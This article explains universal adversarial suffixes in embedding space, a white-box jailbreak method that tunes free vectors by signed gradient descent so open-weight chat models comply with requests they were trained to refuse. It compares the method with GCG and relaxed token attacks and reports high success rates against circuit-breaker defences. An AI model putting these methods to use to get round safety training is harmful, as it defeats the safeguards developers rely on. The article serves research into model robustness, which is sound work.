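# Universal adversarial suffixes in embedding space: testing the worst-case behaviour of language models under white-box access

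## What is an adversarial suffix in embedding space?

An adversarial suffix is a short addition to the end of a request that makes a language model give an answer its developers trained it to withhold. In embedding space, the suffix is made of vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. Anyone who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, can add these vectors to the input once the software has converted the text of the request into vectors too. Researchers call this an embedding suffix, a soft prompt or soft tokens. They use it to test a model's worst-case behaviour, but they disagree about how much it reveals.

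### From a request to a probability

A company might build a maths tutor on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and train it to decline any request that isn't about maths. When a pupil types "Give me a recipe for lentil soup", the tutor apologises and offers help with fractions.

The software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words and word-pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The soup request might become eight tokens. The software then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, per vocabulary entry. All embeddings in a model have the same length D, often 4,096 numbers, so the eight tokens become a grid of eight rows and D columns. Chat software adds rows for the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and for markers that separate the pupil's words from the tutor's. The model's layers process the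 grid and produce, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

Suppose the tutor gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 as its first word and "Sure" a probability of 0.001, and an attacker wants it to begin with "Sure". With a text suffix, the attacker types extra characters after the soup request, and these pass through the vocabulary and the table like any other text. With an embedding suffix, the attacker adds rows after the table lookup, say five below the eight that came from the request, and none of the five has to match a row in the table.

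With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible text suffixes of twenty tokens, which is a finite number because each token comes from a fixed list. An embedding suffix of n vectors can be any point in a continuous space of n times D dimensions, where D is the length of each vector. With five vectors of length 4,096, the attacker has 20,480 numbers to adjust, and each can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

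### Why vectors are easier to tune than words

To search for a suffix, the attacker needs a score. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its response with a target phrase, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup". This score, called the loss, is 6.9 when the probability is 0.001 and 0.1 when it is 0.9. The attacker tries to lower the loss, expecting that a model that has begun to comply will continue.

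The loss is a smooth function of the suffix's embeddings, so each number in the suffix has a slope, the rate at which the loss changes as that number alone increases. Together these slopes form the gradient, and a single backward pass through the model computes all 20,480 of them. The attacker changes every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

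Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount. Their ID numbers are arbitrary, so tokens with adjacent numbers need not be similar. The attacker can compute a gradient at the embedding of "soup", but a small step downhill from there reaches a point that is not the embedding of any token, and rounding that point to the nearest token gives "soup" again.

For text, the gradient is only a rough guide. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou and colleagues, uses it to estimate which single-token swaps would lower the loss, runs the model on a sample of those swaps, and keeps the best one. Checking the swaps this way improves results, and it is necessary because the estimate is linear and a swap may be a large move in embedding space. When the task was to make Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, output an exact string, GCG succeeded in 88 of 100 cases, while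 two earlier gradient-based methods, PEZ and GBDA, never did.

Every text suffix is also a point in embedding space, since its tokens have embeddings. The best embedding suffix of a given length therefore has a loss at least as low as that of the best text suffix of the same length. However, an embedding suffix may not correspond to any text that someone could type.

### One request or many

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, distinguish two goals. An individual attack tunes a suffix s for one request, minimising that request's loss L(s). A universal attack takes N requests and looks for a single s that minimises their average loss:

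(1/N) · [L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + L_N(s)]

In the maths tutor example, an individual suffix extracts the soup recipe, while a universal one should also extract recipes for bread and pancakes and a packing list for a camping trip. Because a universal suffix uses one set of vectors for all N requests, its lowest possible average loss is never below the average that N separately tuned suffixes could reach. A universal attack therefore looks for the suffix that works best on average across requests, and a model that resists it on one request might still comply when given a suffix tuned for that request.

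The universal version is interesting because it is tested on held-out requests, which the attacker set aside before tuning. If a suffix tuned on cookery requests also makes the model comply with camping requests it would otherwise refuse, its effect is more general than reproducing a few memorised openings.

Researchers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of requests for which a judge rates the answer as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, another model or a list of phrases. Schwinn and colleagues used several measures, including one that counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. They point out that nonsense can pass this test. They also introduced a cumulative success rate, the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeds. For individual attacks on Llama 2, a small open-weight model from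 2023, the rate was 68.5% when they counted only the first answer that opened with the target response, and 100% when they counted any success during the attack. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security, conclude that a success rate depends on the model, the access, the sample of requests and the judge as well as the attack.

### Threat models and the worst case

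A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

The main distinction in what attackers know is between black-box access, where they can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access, which Hong and colleagues define as access to the model's parameters, architecture and gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also includes the training data in its definition, so someone who has downloaded an open-weight model but knows nothing about its training data has only "gray-box" access. Work on embedding suffixes uses the looser definition, in which white-box access means having the weights, and with them the gradients and internal values.

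A school that wonders how often the tutor strays into cookery can sample a thousand real requests and count. That measures average behaviour. Worst-case behaviour is the largest change in output that any permitted change of input can cause, and Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write it as a maximum:

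δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

Here f is the model, x the original input, C(x) the set of altered inputs that the threat model permits, and d a measure of how far apart two outputs are. Random sampling is a poor way to find this maximum, so an attack searches for it deliberately. If a system fails once in a billion runs, as in an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

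Even so, a successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, and an attack may fail because the search was weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the latter in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, using test cases where they had ensured that an adversarial text existed. The best text attacks of the time failed to find it.

The permitted set C(x) matters as much as the search. In image research it usually contains only small changes. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on their embedding suffixes because they wanted to find the model's "worst-case output behavior". The 2025 position paper, which has the same first author, notes that an unconstrained attacker can typically get past any defence, and that this setting is more useful as a sanity check than as a realistic threat. Much of the argument over embedding attacks is about the tension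 between these two positions.

### Where the method came from

Universal attacks began with images, which are already arrays of continuous numbers, so gradients apply to them directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern that would change an image classifier's label when added to almost any photograph. For each of six networks, they computed a pattern from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others, which was the original form of the held-out test. With a cap on the change to any single pixel value, the patterns altered the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the unseen images, depending on the network. Surprisingly, each pattern's rate on unseen images was at most two percentage points below its rate on the images used to compute it.

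Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for short token sequences that would push a model towards a chosen output on any input, tuning them on one part of a dataset and testing them on another. Adding three unrelated words to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The paper argues that universality matters because anyone can reuse a universal trigger without access to the model, and because a trigger that does not depend on context exposes general patterns in what the model has learned. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), Gao and Oates, also in 2019, found a universal perturbation in embedding space, a single small vector that caused text classifiers to make errors when added to every token's embedding.

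The technique of giving a language model vectors that match no word began as an efficient way to adapt a large model to a task. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze the model, put a few free vectors in front of the embedded text and trained only those vectors by gradient descent. For T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors contained 20,480 numbers. At that model size, the method (with 100 vectors by default) matched retraining the entire model on a set of language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results. An embedding suffix is trained in the same way but for a different goal, and it goes after the request instead of before it.

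In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported that the better of two existing text attacks succeeded in up to 84% of cases against GPT-2, an older model without safety training, but in at most 8% against the chat model Vicuna. Altered images worked easily against chat models that also accepted images. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would close this gap between text and image attacks. GCG, published a month later, elicited 99 of 100 unwanted behaviours from Vicuna. Zou and colleagues also tuned suffixes on several requests and several open models at once. These suffixes worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have, at rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% for Claude.

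Research had focused on suffixes that people could type into someone else's chatbot. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (October 2023) pointed out that a person with an open-weight model doesn't need to type anything, and proposed treating embedding attacks on chat models as a separate threat model. Against Llama 2, they obtained the target response for every request in a standard test set after an average of 8.8 passes through the model, orders of magnitude faster than text attacks. An attack counted as successful if the reply began as intended, even if the rest was not useful, and some replies became repetitive after the opening. Each attack was also made for a single request. The universal embedding suffix followed in the 2024 paper.

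### Six things to specify

The October 2023 paper also lists six dimensions that a threat model for a language model needs to specify, and an embedding suffix has a definite position on each.

| Dimension | The range of options | An embedding suffix |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One written to stop the attack, a standard one, or none | Often none, since whoever runs the model decides |
| Input prompt | Additions at a set place, or changes to any part of the input | Additions after the request, which stays as it was |
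| Input modalities | Text only, or also images and audio | Text only, though the vectors are as continuous as an image |
| Target | A fixed string, a behaviour tied to one instruction, or any unwanted behaviour | Tuned towards a fixed opening, judged on the behaviour that follows |
| Token budget | A set number of tokens, or no limit | A set number of vectors, with no limit on their size |
| Attack stage | Natural-language input, or embeddings | Embeddings |

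Small differences in what the attacker is allowed to change can invalidate a result. Schwinn and colleagues examined a recent defence with a mathematical guarantee and found that the guarantee assumed the input contained a fixed, recognisably harmful request. The guarantee no longer held once they let the attacker reword the request.

Embedding suffixes differ from typed input most in the stage at which the attack takes place. Attacking at this stage requires access to the model's weights. It also ties the suffix to one model, because each model has its own embedding space and vectors tuned for one can't simply be reused in another.

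## How is a single suffix optimised against many requests?

Schwinn and colleagues tune a universal embedding suffix by keeping the model's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusting the suffix to lower the average loss over a training set of requests. The method needs two formulas, one for the loss and one for the adjustment.

### The loss on a target response

A model gives probabilities for one token at a time, so the probability of a target response such as "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup" is a product: the probability of "Sure", times the probability of a comma after "Sure", and so on. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, the cross-entropy loss:

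L(s) = −[log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log p(y_K | x, s, y₁, …, y_K₋₁)]

Here x is the embedded request, s is the suffix, and y₁ to y_K are the K tokens of the target response. Each p is the probability the model assigns to a target token, given the request, the suffix and the target tokens before it.

The attacker can compute this without having the model generate any text. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) defines the input as the request, the suffix and the target response joined end to end. One pass through the model then gives the probabilities of all K target tokens.

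In an invented example, the tutor gives the first five target tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Their losses add up to about 7.4, of which the first token, "Sure", accounts for 6.9. The suffix mainly has to make "Sure" more likely, because the later tokens are easy to predict once "Sure" is there.

### Averaging over requests

The universal attack minimises the mean of this loss over N training requests. Each loss Lᵢ uses its own request xᵢ and target response yᵢ, but the suffix s is the same in all of them. The tutor should begin "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup" after the soup request and "Sure, here is a recipe for bread" after the bread request. A suffix that pushed the model towards the word "soup" would lower one loss and raise the other, so the name of the dish has to come from the request. The targets can also be identical. Schwinn and colleagues used "Sure,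 the answer is" for every request in TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious content for testing unlearning.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so for each number in the suffix, the attacker computes one slope per request and takes the mean. One steep slope can outweigh several shallow ones. If the slopes for three requests are −0.9, +0.2 and +0.3, their mean is about −0.13, and the attacker increases the number even though this raises two of the three losses. Requests on which the target response is already very likely tend to have shallow slopes, so the mean depends more on the requests that still fail.

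A full step over N requests takes N forward and N backward passes through the model, which may not all fit in memory at once. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, a longer version of their work, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) computed the gradients in small batches and summed them before changing the suffix.

### The signed step

Once the attacker has the gradient, the suffix changes as follows:

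sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − α · sign(∇L(sₜ))

The subscript t counts the steps, and L is the loss of one request or the mean loss of many, depending on the attack. ∇L is the gradient with respect to the suffix, one slope for each of its numbers. The sign function replaces every positive slope with +1 and every negative slope with −1. The step size α sets how far each number then moves, and the minus sign makes it move downhill. (The formula in Schwinn and colleagues' October 2023 paper has a plus sign, which would increase the loss. Both versions of the 2024 paper have the minus.)

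With α = 0.001, the value in the 2024 paper, every number in the suffix with a non-zero slope changes by 0.001 at each step, whether its slope is 5 or 0.00005.

Schwinn and colleagues also tried update rules that keep the steepness of the slope, which the signed step discards. Plain gradient descent subtracts α times the gradient, so steep slopes cause large changes and shallow ones almost none. A scaled variant divides the gradient by its overall length, which fixes the length of the step but preserves the proportions between the numbers. Momentum carries over part of the previous steps. Their February 2024 preprint also lists Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each number's step using running averages of its recent slopes and their squares. They chose the signed step because it was the most stable. In 2023, they had explained that the sign makes the step independent of the size of the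 gradient. Their attack also worked without the sign, but took roughly ten times as many iterations.

### What the attack changes, and what it leaves alone

The attack changes all the suffix vectors at once, using a step of 0.001, which is small enough for the gradient to stay accurate when they all change together. GCG swaps only one token per iteration because each swap can be a large jump. Changing the vectors together ignores the fact that each one affects how the model processes those after it. The gradient for the fifth vector, for example, is calculated as if the first four stay fixed. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this and observe that the attack seems to work anyway.

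The vectors have no size limit, because an attacker who runs the model doesn't need to hide them, but they don't necessarily change much. In 200 steps of 0.001, each number can move by at most 0.2. Individual attacks needed nine iterations on average to get an affirmative response, and nine steps can move each number by at most 0.009. Larger changes may be counterproductive. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked a model that developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, larger perturbations were associated with less fluent text and fewer correct answers.

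The attack leaves the request's own embeddings unchanged. The 2023 version could alter every vector in the prompt. Schwinn and colleagues avoided this in their 2024 preprint because it risked overfitting, where the search produces the target response but makes the text that follows worse. A universal attack's vectors must also work after requests that the attacker has not seen, so they cannot depend on edits to any particular request.

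Schwinn and colleagues generally started the search from the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks. In the preprint, they found that the starting point had no considerable effect. When they later attacked two models protected by a defence called circuit breaking, they started from ordinary English sentences instead, which gave better answers. Starting from one repeated character often made the model repeat that character in its output.

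The optimisation ran for 200 steps on most models and 2,000 on the two with circuit breaking, and the suffix was tested at 20 evenly spaced points. At each point the model wrote 100 tokens "following the instruction, adversarial embedding, and target of the attack". It is unclear from this wording whether the model had to produce the target response itself or received it as part of its input. If the target response was in the input, the test combined the suffix with prefilling, in which someone writes the first words of the answer and the model continues, and those words could account for some of the measured success.

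### A toy example

The following example is invented. The suffix s is a single vector of two numbers, and the probability of the target response is

P = sigmoid(v·s − m), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The vector v = (0.5, −0.25) describes how the toy model reacts to the suffix s, so v·s is 0.5 times the first number in s minus 0.25 times the second. The request's resistance is m. The attacker trains the suffix on requests for bread, soup and a packing list, with resistances of 1, 2 and 3, and holds out a request for pancakes (2.5) and one for a poem (5).

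The suffix starts at (0, 0) and the step size is 1. The loss for each request is −log P, and its gradient is −(1 − P)·v. For all three training requests, the gradient's first number is negative and its second is positive. Subtracting the signs, (−1, +1), moves the suffix to (1, −1), which raises v·s from 0 to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The signs never change in this example, so each later step adds another 0.75 to v·s.

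| Step | v·s | P, bread (m = 1) | P, soup (m = 2) | P, packing list (m = 3) | Mean training loss | P, pancakes (held out, m = 2.5) | P, poem (held out, m = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 2.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.56 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
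| 4 | 3.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

After five steps, the mean loss has fallen from 2.16 to 0.20. The suffix generalises to the pancake request, whose probability has risen from 0.08 to 0.78, but fails on the poem request, whose probability is only 0.22. The training loss does not reflect this failure, because no training request is as resistant as the poem. Two more steps would raise the poem's probability to 0.56.

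Plain gradient descent with the same step size would be much slower here. The gradient is never longer than v, and it shrinks as the probabilities rise. After five plain steps, v·s is only about 1.22 and the mean loss is still 1.23. A larger step size would make up for some of this, but the attacker would have to find one that suits the model.

The toy example makes the attacker's task easier by having every request react to the suffix through the same vector v. If the poem request reacted through −v instead, each step that helped with the bread request would make the poem less likely. Real requests could lie anywhere between these cases, and finding out where requires testing the suffix on held-out requests.

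### Tokens, mixtures of tokens and free vectors

An embedding suffix can't be typed into a chat window, so researchers have also looked for methods that keep the speed of gradient descent but produce text. Most of these start by representing each token as a one-hot row, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token itself and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this row by the embedding table gives the token's embedding.

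The relaxed methods let the entries in each row be non-negative fractions that add up to 1. A row with 0.5 for "soup" and 0.5 for "bread" gives the point halfway between the two embeddings. Every real token is also such a mixture, and a free embedding suffix could use any mixture, so the lowest loss that mixtures can reach lies between the lowest losses for text and for free vectors.

A free suffix can reach points in embedding space that no mixture of token embeddings can, even though it has fewer numbers to adjust than a relaxed suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and embeddings of length 4,096, a free suffix of 20 positions has 81,920 adjustable numbers, while a relaxed one has 640,000.

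Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, search over token mixtures. With a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, a gradient step might change a position's row from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.4, −0.1), which is no longer a valid mixture. The method then projects the row onto the closest valid mixture by subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting anything negative to zero. The result is (0.75, 0.25, 0), so the third token has dropped out. This helps because the search must finish with a single token in each position.

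A second projection uses the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared entries, to push the row further from an even blend. The index is 0 for a single token, 0.5 for an even mix of two, and 0.375 for the row above. At every step, the method also rounds each row to its largest entry, computes the loss of the resulting real text and keeps the best text so far. In one example with Falcon 7B Instruct, the projections narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10.

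Exponentiated gradient descent, the method of Biswas and colleagues, multiplies where the other method subtracts:

new entry = old entry · exp(−η · slope) / z

Here η is the step size, and z is the number that makes the new row add up to 1. No entry can become negative, so this step always produces a valid mixture. With the same starting row and slopes as before and η = 1, the result is about (0.61, 0.27, 0.12). The unhelpful token's weight has shrunk, but under this rule it never reaches zero. Biswas and colleagues therefore add terms to the loss that make the rows sharper over time. They prove that the basic method converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small enough. The proof does not cover the version with Adam, which they used in their experiments.

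A relaxed search doesn't have to target a fixed opening to the model's answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the cycle of gradient, projection and rounding, but samples answers from the model at each step and computes the loss from them.

Schwinn and colleagues found that tuning free vectors and rounding them to the nearest tokens at the end does not give effective text attacks. Rounding during the search is an older idea. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) describes methods that take a small step from a token's embedding and switch to the nearest token. Bailey and colleagues (2023) report in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that trained soft prompts occupy different regions of embedding space from natural language. This may be why rounding at the end works poorly, since the nearest token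 could be a poor substitute for the vector.

Biswas and colleagues tested all these approaches on the same requests, the first 50 from each of four datasets. An answer counted as a success only if two automated judges agreed. The table gives the percentage of the 200 requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (real tokens) | 13.5 | 25.5 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
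| Projected gradient descent (mixtures) | 8.5 | 29.5 | 46.0 | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| Exponentiated gradient descent (mixtures) | 20.5 | 31.5 | 60.0 | 50.5 | 45.5 |
| Free vectors, rounded to tokens | 6.0 | 19.0 | 30.0 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| Exponentiated gradient descent, one suffix per dataset | 12.5 | 37.5 | 52.0 | 25.5 | 30.0 |

The row for free vectors doesn't measure how well those vectors work before rounding. It also isn't a clean test of the original attack, because Biswas and colleagues used a step size of 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 of the 2024 paper. They reimplemented projected gradient descent because the original code was not public. Projected gradient descent beat GCG on Vicuna, the model for which Geisler and colleagues had tuned it, and did worse than GCG on the other four models.

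The last row shows the universal attack in real tokens, which uses a single suffix for all 50 requests in a dataset. On four of the five models it did worse than separate suffixes, as expected, since one suffix had to work for every request. On Vicuna it did better, which can happen because a search doesn't always find the lowest loss, and the lowest loss doesn't always give the best answer. Biswas and colleagues scored these universal suffixes on the same requests they had used for tuning, so the figures don't measure how well the suffixes work on new requests.

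### The cost compared with text attacks

Schwinn and colleagues compared individual embedding attacks with four text attacks: GCG; AutoDAN, which improves prompts with a genetic algorithm; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt; and an "adaptive" attack, which needs a hand-made template for each model. They omitted the adaptive attack for the two models with circuit breaking (CB in the table) because they had no template for either.

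| Model | Success: GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR | Success: adaptive | Success: embedding | Time: text attacks | Time: embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 65.5–89.5% | 100% | 100% | 213–2,036 s | 1.2 s |
| Mistral | 61.0–93.0% | 100% | 100% | 231–2,216 s | 1.1 s |
| Llama 2 | 0.5–34.5% | 100% | 100% | 223–1,996 s | 1.2 s |
| Mistral-CB | 0–23.3% | – | 100% | 243–1,337 s | 1.3 s |
| Llama 3-CB | 0% | – | 100% | 256–1,405 s | 1.4 s |

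On these figures, the embedding attack is about 180 to 2,000 times faster than the text attacks, and it is the only one that reliably gets past circuit breaking. However, the paper does not define what the times cover, which makes the speed comparison less certain.

These times can hardly cover the whole search. The models with circuit breaking got 2,000 steps and the others 200, yet the times differ by only a few tenths of a second. Running 2,000 steps in 1.4 seconds would also require more than 1,400 forward and backward passes per second through a model with 8 billion parameters. The times fit much better with the nine iterations an individual attack needed, on average, to get an affirmative response. They could also be averages over requests that ran in parallel.

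Later measurements make the nine-iteration reading plausible. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) timed signed-gradient attacks on input embeddings. Ten steps took about 2 seconds per prompt on the 2025 model Qwen3-4B, and the paper's throughput figures imply about 1.4 seconds on Llama 2. This is only a rough check, because the attack limits how much the embeddings can change and the hardware may have differed. At those speeds, 200 steps would take around half a minute and 2,000 steps between four and a half and seven minutes. A full run against a model with circuit breaking would then take about as long as the faster text attacks.

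It probably takes about a second to make the model start its answer as intended. A thorough test, with the full number of steps and 20 checks along the way, should take longer.

Counting model calls allows attacks to be compared regardless of hardware. According to Geisler and colleagues, searches over real tokens typically need more than 100,000 calls. GCG, in the configuration that Biswas and colleagues used, tries 512 candidate swaps per iteration, so 200 iterations take 102,400 calls, more than ten thousand times the embedding attack's nine iterations. The difference in running time is smaller, partly because GCG can run many candidates in parallel.

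Relaxed searches fall in between. On Vicuna, Geisler and colleagues completed 28.2 iterations per second with projected gradient descent and 0.3 with GCG. Within 60 seconds per request, projected gradient descent had a success rate of 87% and GCG 83%. For their own method, they ran 25 requests in parallel and divided the time among them, which understates the time needed by an attacker with only one request. Their judge was also lenient. It checked for refusal phrases and gave a 40% success rate to GBDA, an older relaxed method that barely raised the probability of the target response.

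The comparison of success rates is also slightly uneven. The embedding attack got credit for a success at any of its 20 checks, and the preprint had shown for Llama 2 how much this can add. A text attack that produces one final prompt gets a single chance. PAIR also works without the model's weights, which is a harder problem. Still, the scoring alone can't explain the gap on the models with circuit breaking, since at least one text attack scored zero on each of them.

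All of these times are for individual attacks, which start again with every new request. A universal suffix takes more computation to make, because each full step uses every request in the training set. With 100 requests, nine steps would take 900 forward and backward passes, about as many as 100 individual attacks of nine steps each. After that, the attacker can append the finished vectors to any new request without computing another gradient.

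## How well does the suffix work on requests it was not trained on?

Schwinn and colleagues trained universal suffixes on the first half of the standard requests in HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and tested them on the other half. A single run of the attack made Llama 2 comply with 91.6% of the held-out requests, Mistral-CB with 97.5% and Llama 3-CB with 96.25%. The last two models are protected by circuit breaking. All three date from 2023 or 2024.

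### How many requests were held out

The paper doesn't give the number of requests, but two of the three rates suggest it was about 80. *StructTransform* (2025), a study of a different attack, reports 159 standard requests in HarmBench's test set, and half of that is about 80. A rate of 97.5% is 78 out of 80, and 96.25% is 77 out of 80. The Llama 2 figure doesn't fit, since 73 out of 80 is 91.25% and 74 out of 80 is 92.5%. It may be an average of several runs or come from a different number of requests.

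If there were 80 requests, the 95% confidence intervals are about 83% to 96% for Llama 2, 91% to 99% for Mistral-CB and 90% to 99% for Llama 3-CB. These intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that the defended models are easier to attack than Llama 2. The conditions also differed, because the attack ran for longer on the defended models.

The intervals cover only the uncertainty from which requests were tested. They leave out variation in which suffix the search finds, and this matters a great deal for text suffixes. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that some GCG suffixes work on many more unseen requests than others. Schwinn and colleagues report one rate per model and no spread across repeated runs.

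On Llama 2, 50 iterations of fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains the model's weights, gave a success rate of 88.8% on the held-out half. The universal suffix matched this after 9 iterations and reached 91.6% after 20. However, the preprint reports the same 88.8% for fine-tuning on a different set of requests, so one of the two figures may have been left in by mistake.

### Less training data and the wrong kind of success

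In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues used AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They trained suffixes of 1, 5 and 20 vectors on either 260 or 130 of the requests and tested them on the rest. They judged the answers by looking for refusal phrases. The table gives the success rate of the last suffix in each run and the cumulative rate over all the suffixes saved during the run. One of the models, Llama Guard, is a content filter built from Llama 2.

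| Model | Training requests | Last suffix, % (1 / 5 / 20 vectors) | Cumulative, % (1 / 5 / 20 vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 260 | 90.8 / 67.3 / 79.6 | 99.2 / 98.8 / 98.8 |
| Llama 2 | 130 | 89.7 / 89.0 / 66.9 | 98.5 / 100 / 99.0 |
| Vicuna | 260 | 93.8 / 92.7 / 83.8 | 98.1 / 98.1 / 98.1 |
| Vicuna | 130 | 83.8 / 85.9 / 85.1 | 97.7 / 97.9 / 97.9 |
| Llama Guard | 260 | 97.3 / 98.1 / 96.5 | 99.6 / 98.8 / 99.2 |
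| Llama Guard | 130 | 97.4 / 98.2 / 98.2 | 99.5 / 100 / 100 |
| Mistral | 260 | 98.1 / 98.1 / 98.1 | 98.1 / 98.1 / 98.1 |
| Mistral | 130 | 97.7 / 97.7 / 97.7 | 97.9 / 97.7 / 97.7 |

Less training data sometimes gave a better suffix. With five vectors on Llama 2, halving the training set raised the last suffix's success rate from 67.3% to 89.0%. Easier test requests can't explain the rise. The test set used with the halved training set contained all 260 requests from the other test set plus 130 more. Even if the suffix worked on all 130, it must have worked on at least 217 of the original 260, or 83%.

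The last suffix did better with less data in five of the twelve pairs in the table and worse in the other seven, so less data doesn't generally help. Most of the differences are small, and the 22-point jump in one cell could be chance, given how much suffixes vary.

Schwinn and colleagues think that less data helped because it meant fewer optimisation steps. In every setting they tested, the suffix from the final iteration was less successful than earlier ones, even though the search had kept lowering the training loss.

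This is overfitting, which can take two forms. A suffix can overfit to its training requests, so that it works on requests about bread and soup but not on requests about pancakes. It can also overfit to the target response, because the loss covers only the opening words. A suffix can make the opening almost certain and still disturb the model so much that it repeats itself, drifts off topic or returns to an apology. More optimisation steps can then make the answers worse, even on the training requests.

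The preprint contains signs of overfitting both to the training requests and to the target response. When Schwinn and colleagues trained a 20-vector suffix for Llama 2 on all 520 requests and tested it on the same 520, the final suffix succeeded on 95.6%, against 79.6% for the suffix trained on half of them and tested on the rest. Overfitting to the training requests would produce such a gap. On Vicuna, however, the suffixes trained on all the requests did worse on those same requests (85.4%, 87.1% and 71.2% for 1, 5 and 20 vectors) than the suffixes trained on half did on unseen ones. Unfamiliar requests can't explain these lower success rates, and overfitting to the target response is the more natural explanation.

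### How many vectors are enough

A suffix of one vector was often enough. On Llama 2, a single vector (4,096 numbers) worked on 90.8% of 260 unseen requests, more than either of the longer suffixes trained on the same data. On Vicuna, 20 vectors did worse than one when the training set was large and slightly better when it was small. On Mistral, the number of vectors made almost no difference.

More vectors did help individual attacks on Llama 2. The success rate, measured on the first answer that opened with the target response, rose from 53.8% with one vector to 68.5% with 20. Extra vectors make a difficult target response easier to reach, but they also give the search more room to overfit. Longer suffixes drew out fewer correct answers to the questions about Harry Potter, which fits this explanation.

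On Mistral, the attack failed on the same twelve AdvBench requests at every suffix length, which is suspiciously uniform. Eleven of them contain the word "illegal", and the target response normally repeats the wording of the request. If the list of refusal phrases included "illegal", the judge would have counted a fully compliant answer as a refusal. This is a guess, because Schwinn and colleagues give only a few examples from the list, but it would explain why changing the attack did not change the result.

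### One suffix or twenty

The cumulative rates in the table are all at least 97.7%, but the last suffix sometimes worked on only two thirds of the requests. For Llama 2 with five vectors and 260 training requests, the cumulative rate is 98.8% and the last suffix's rate is 67.3%. The cumulative rate is higher because it counts a request as a success if the attack worked at any of the 20 checks.

The figures can differ a lot. Suppose, for example, someone attacks the maths tutor and saves four versions of the suffix.

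| Held-out request | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake recipe | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Poem | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Packing list | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Birthday card | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Film review | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Success rate | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

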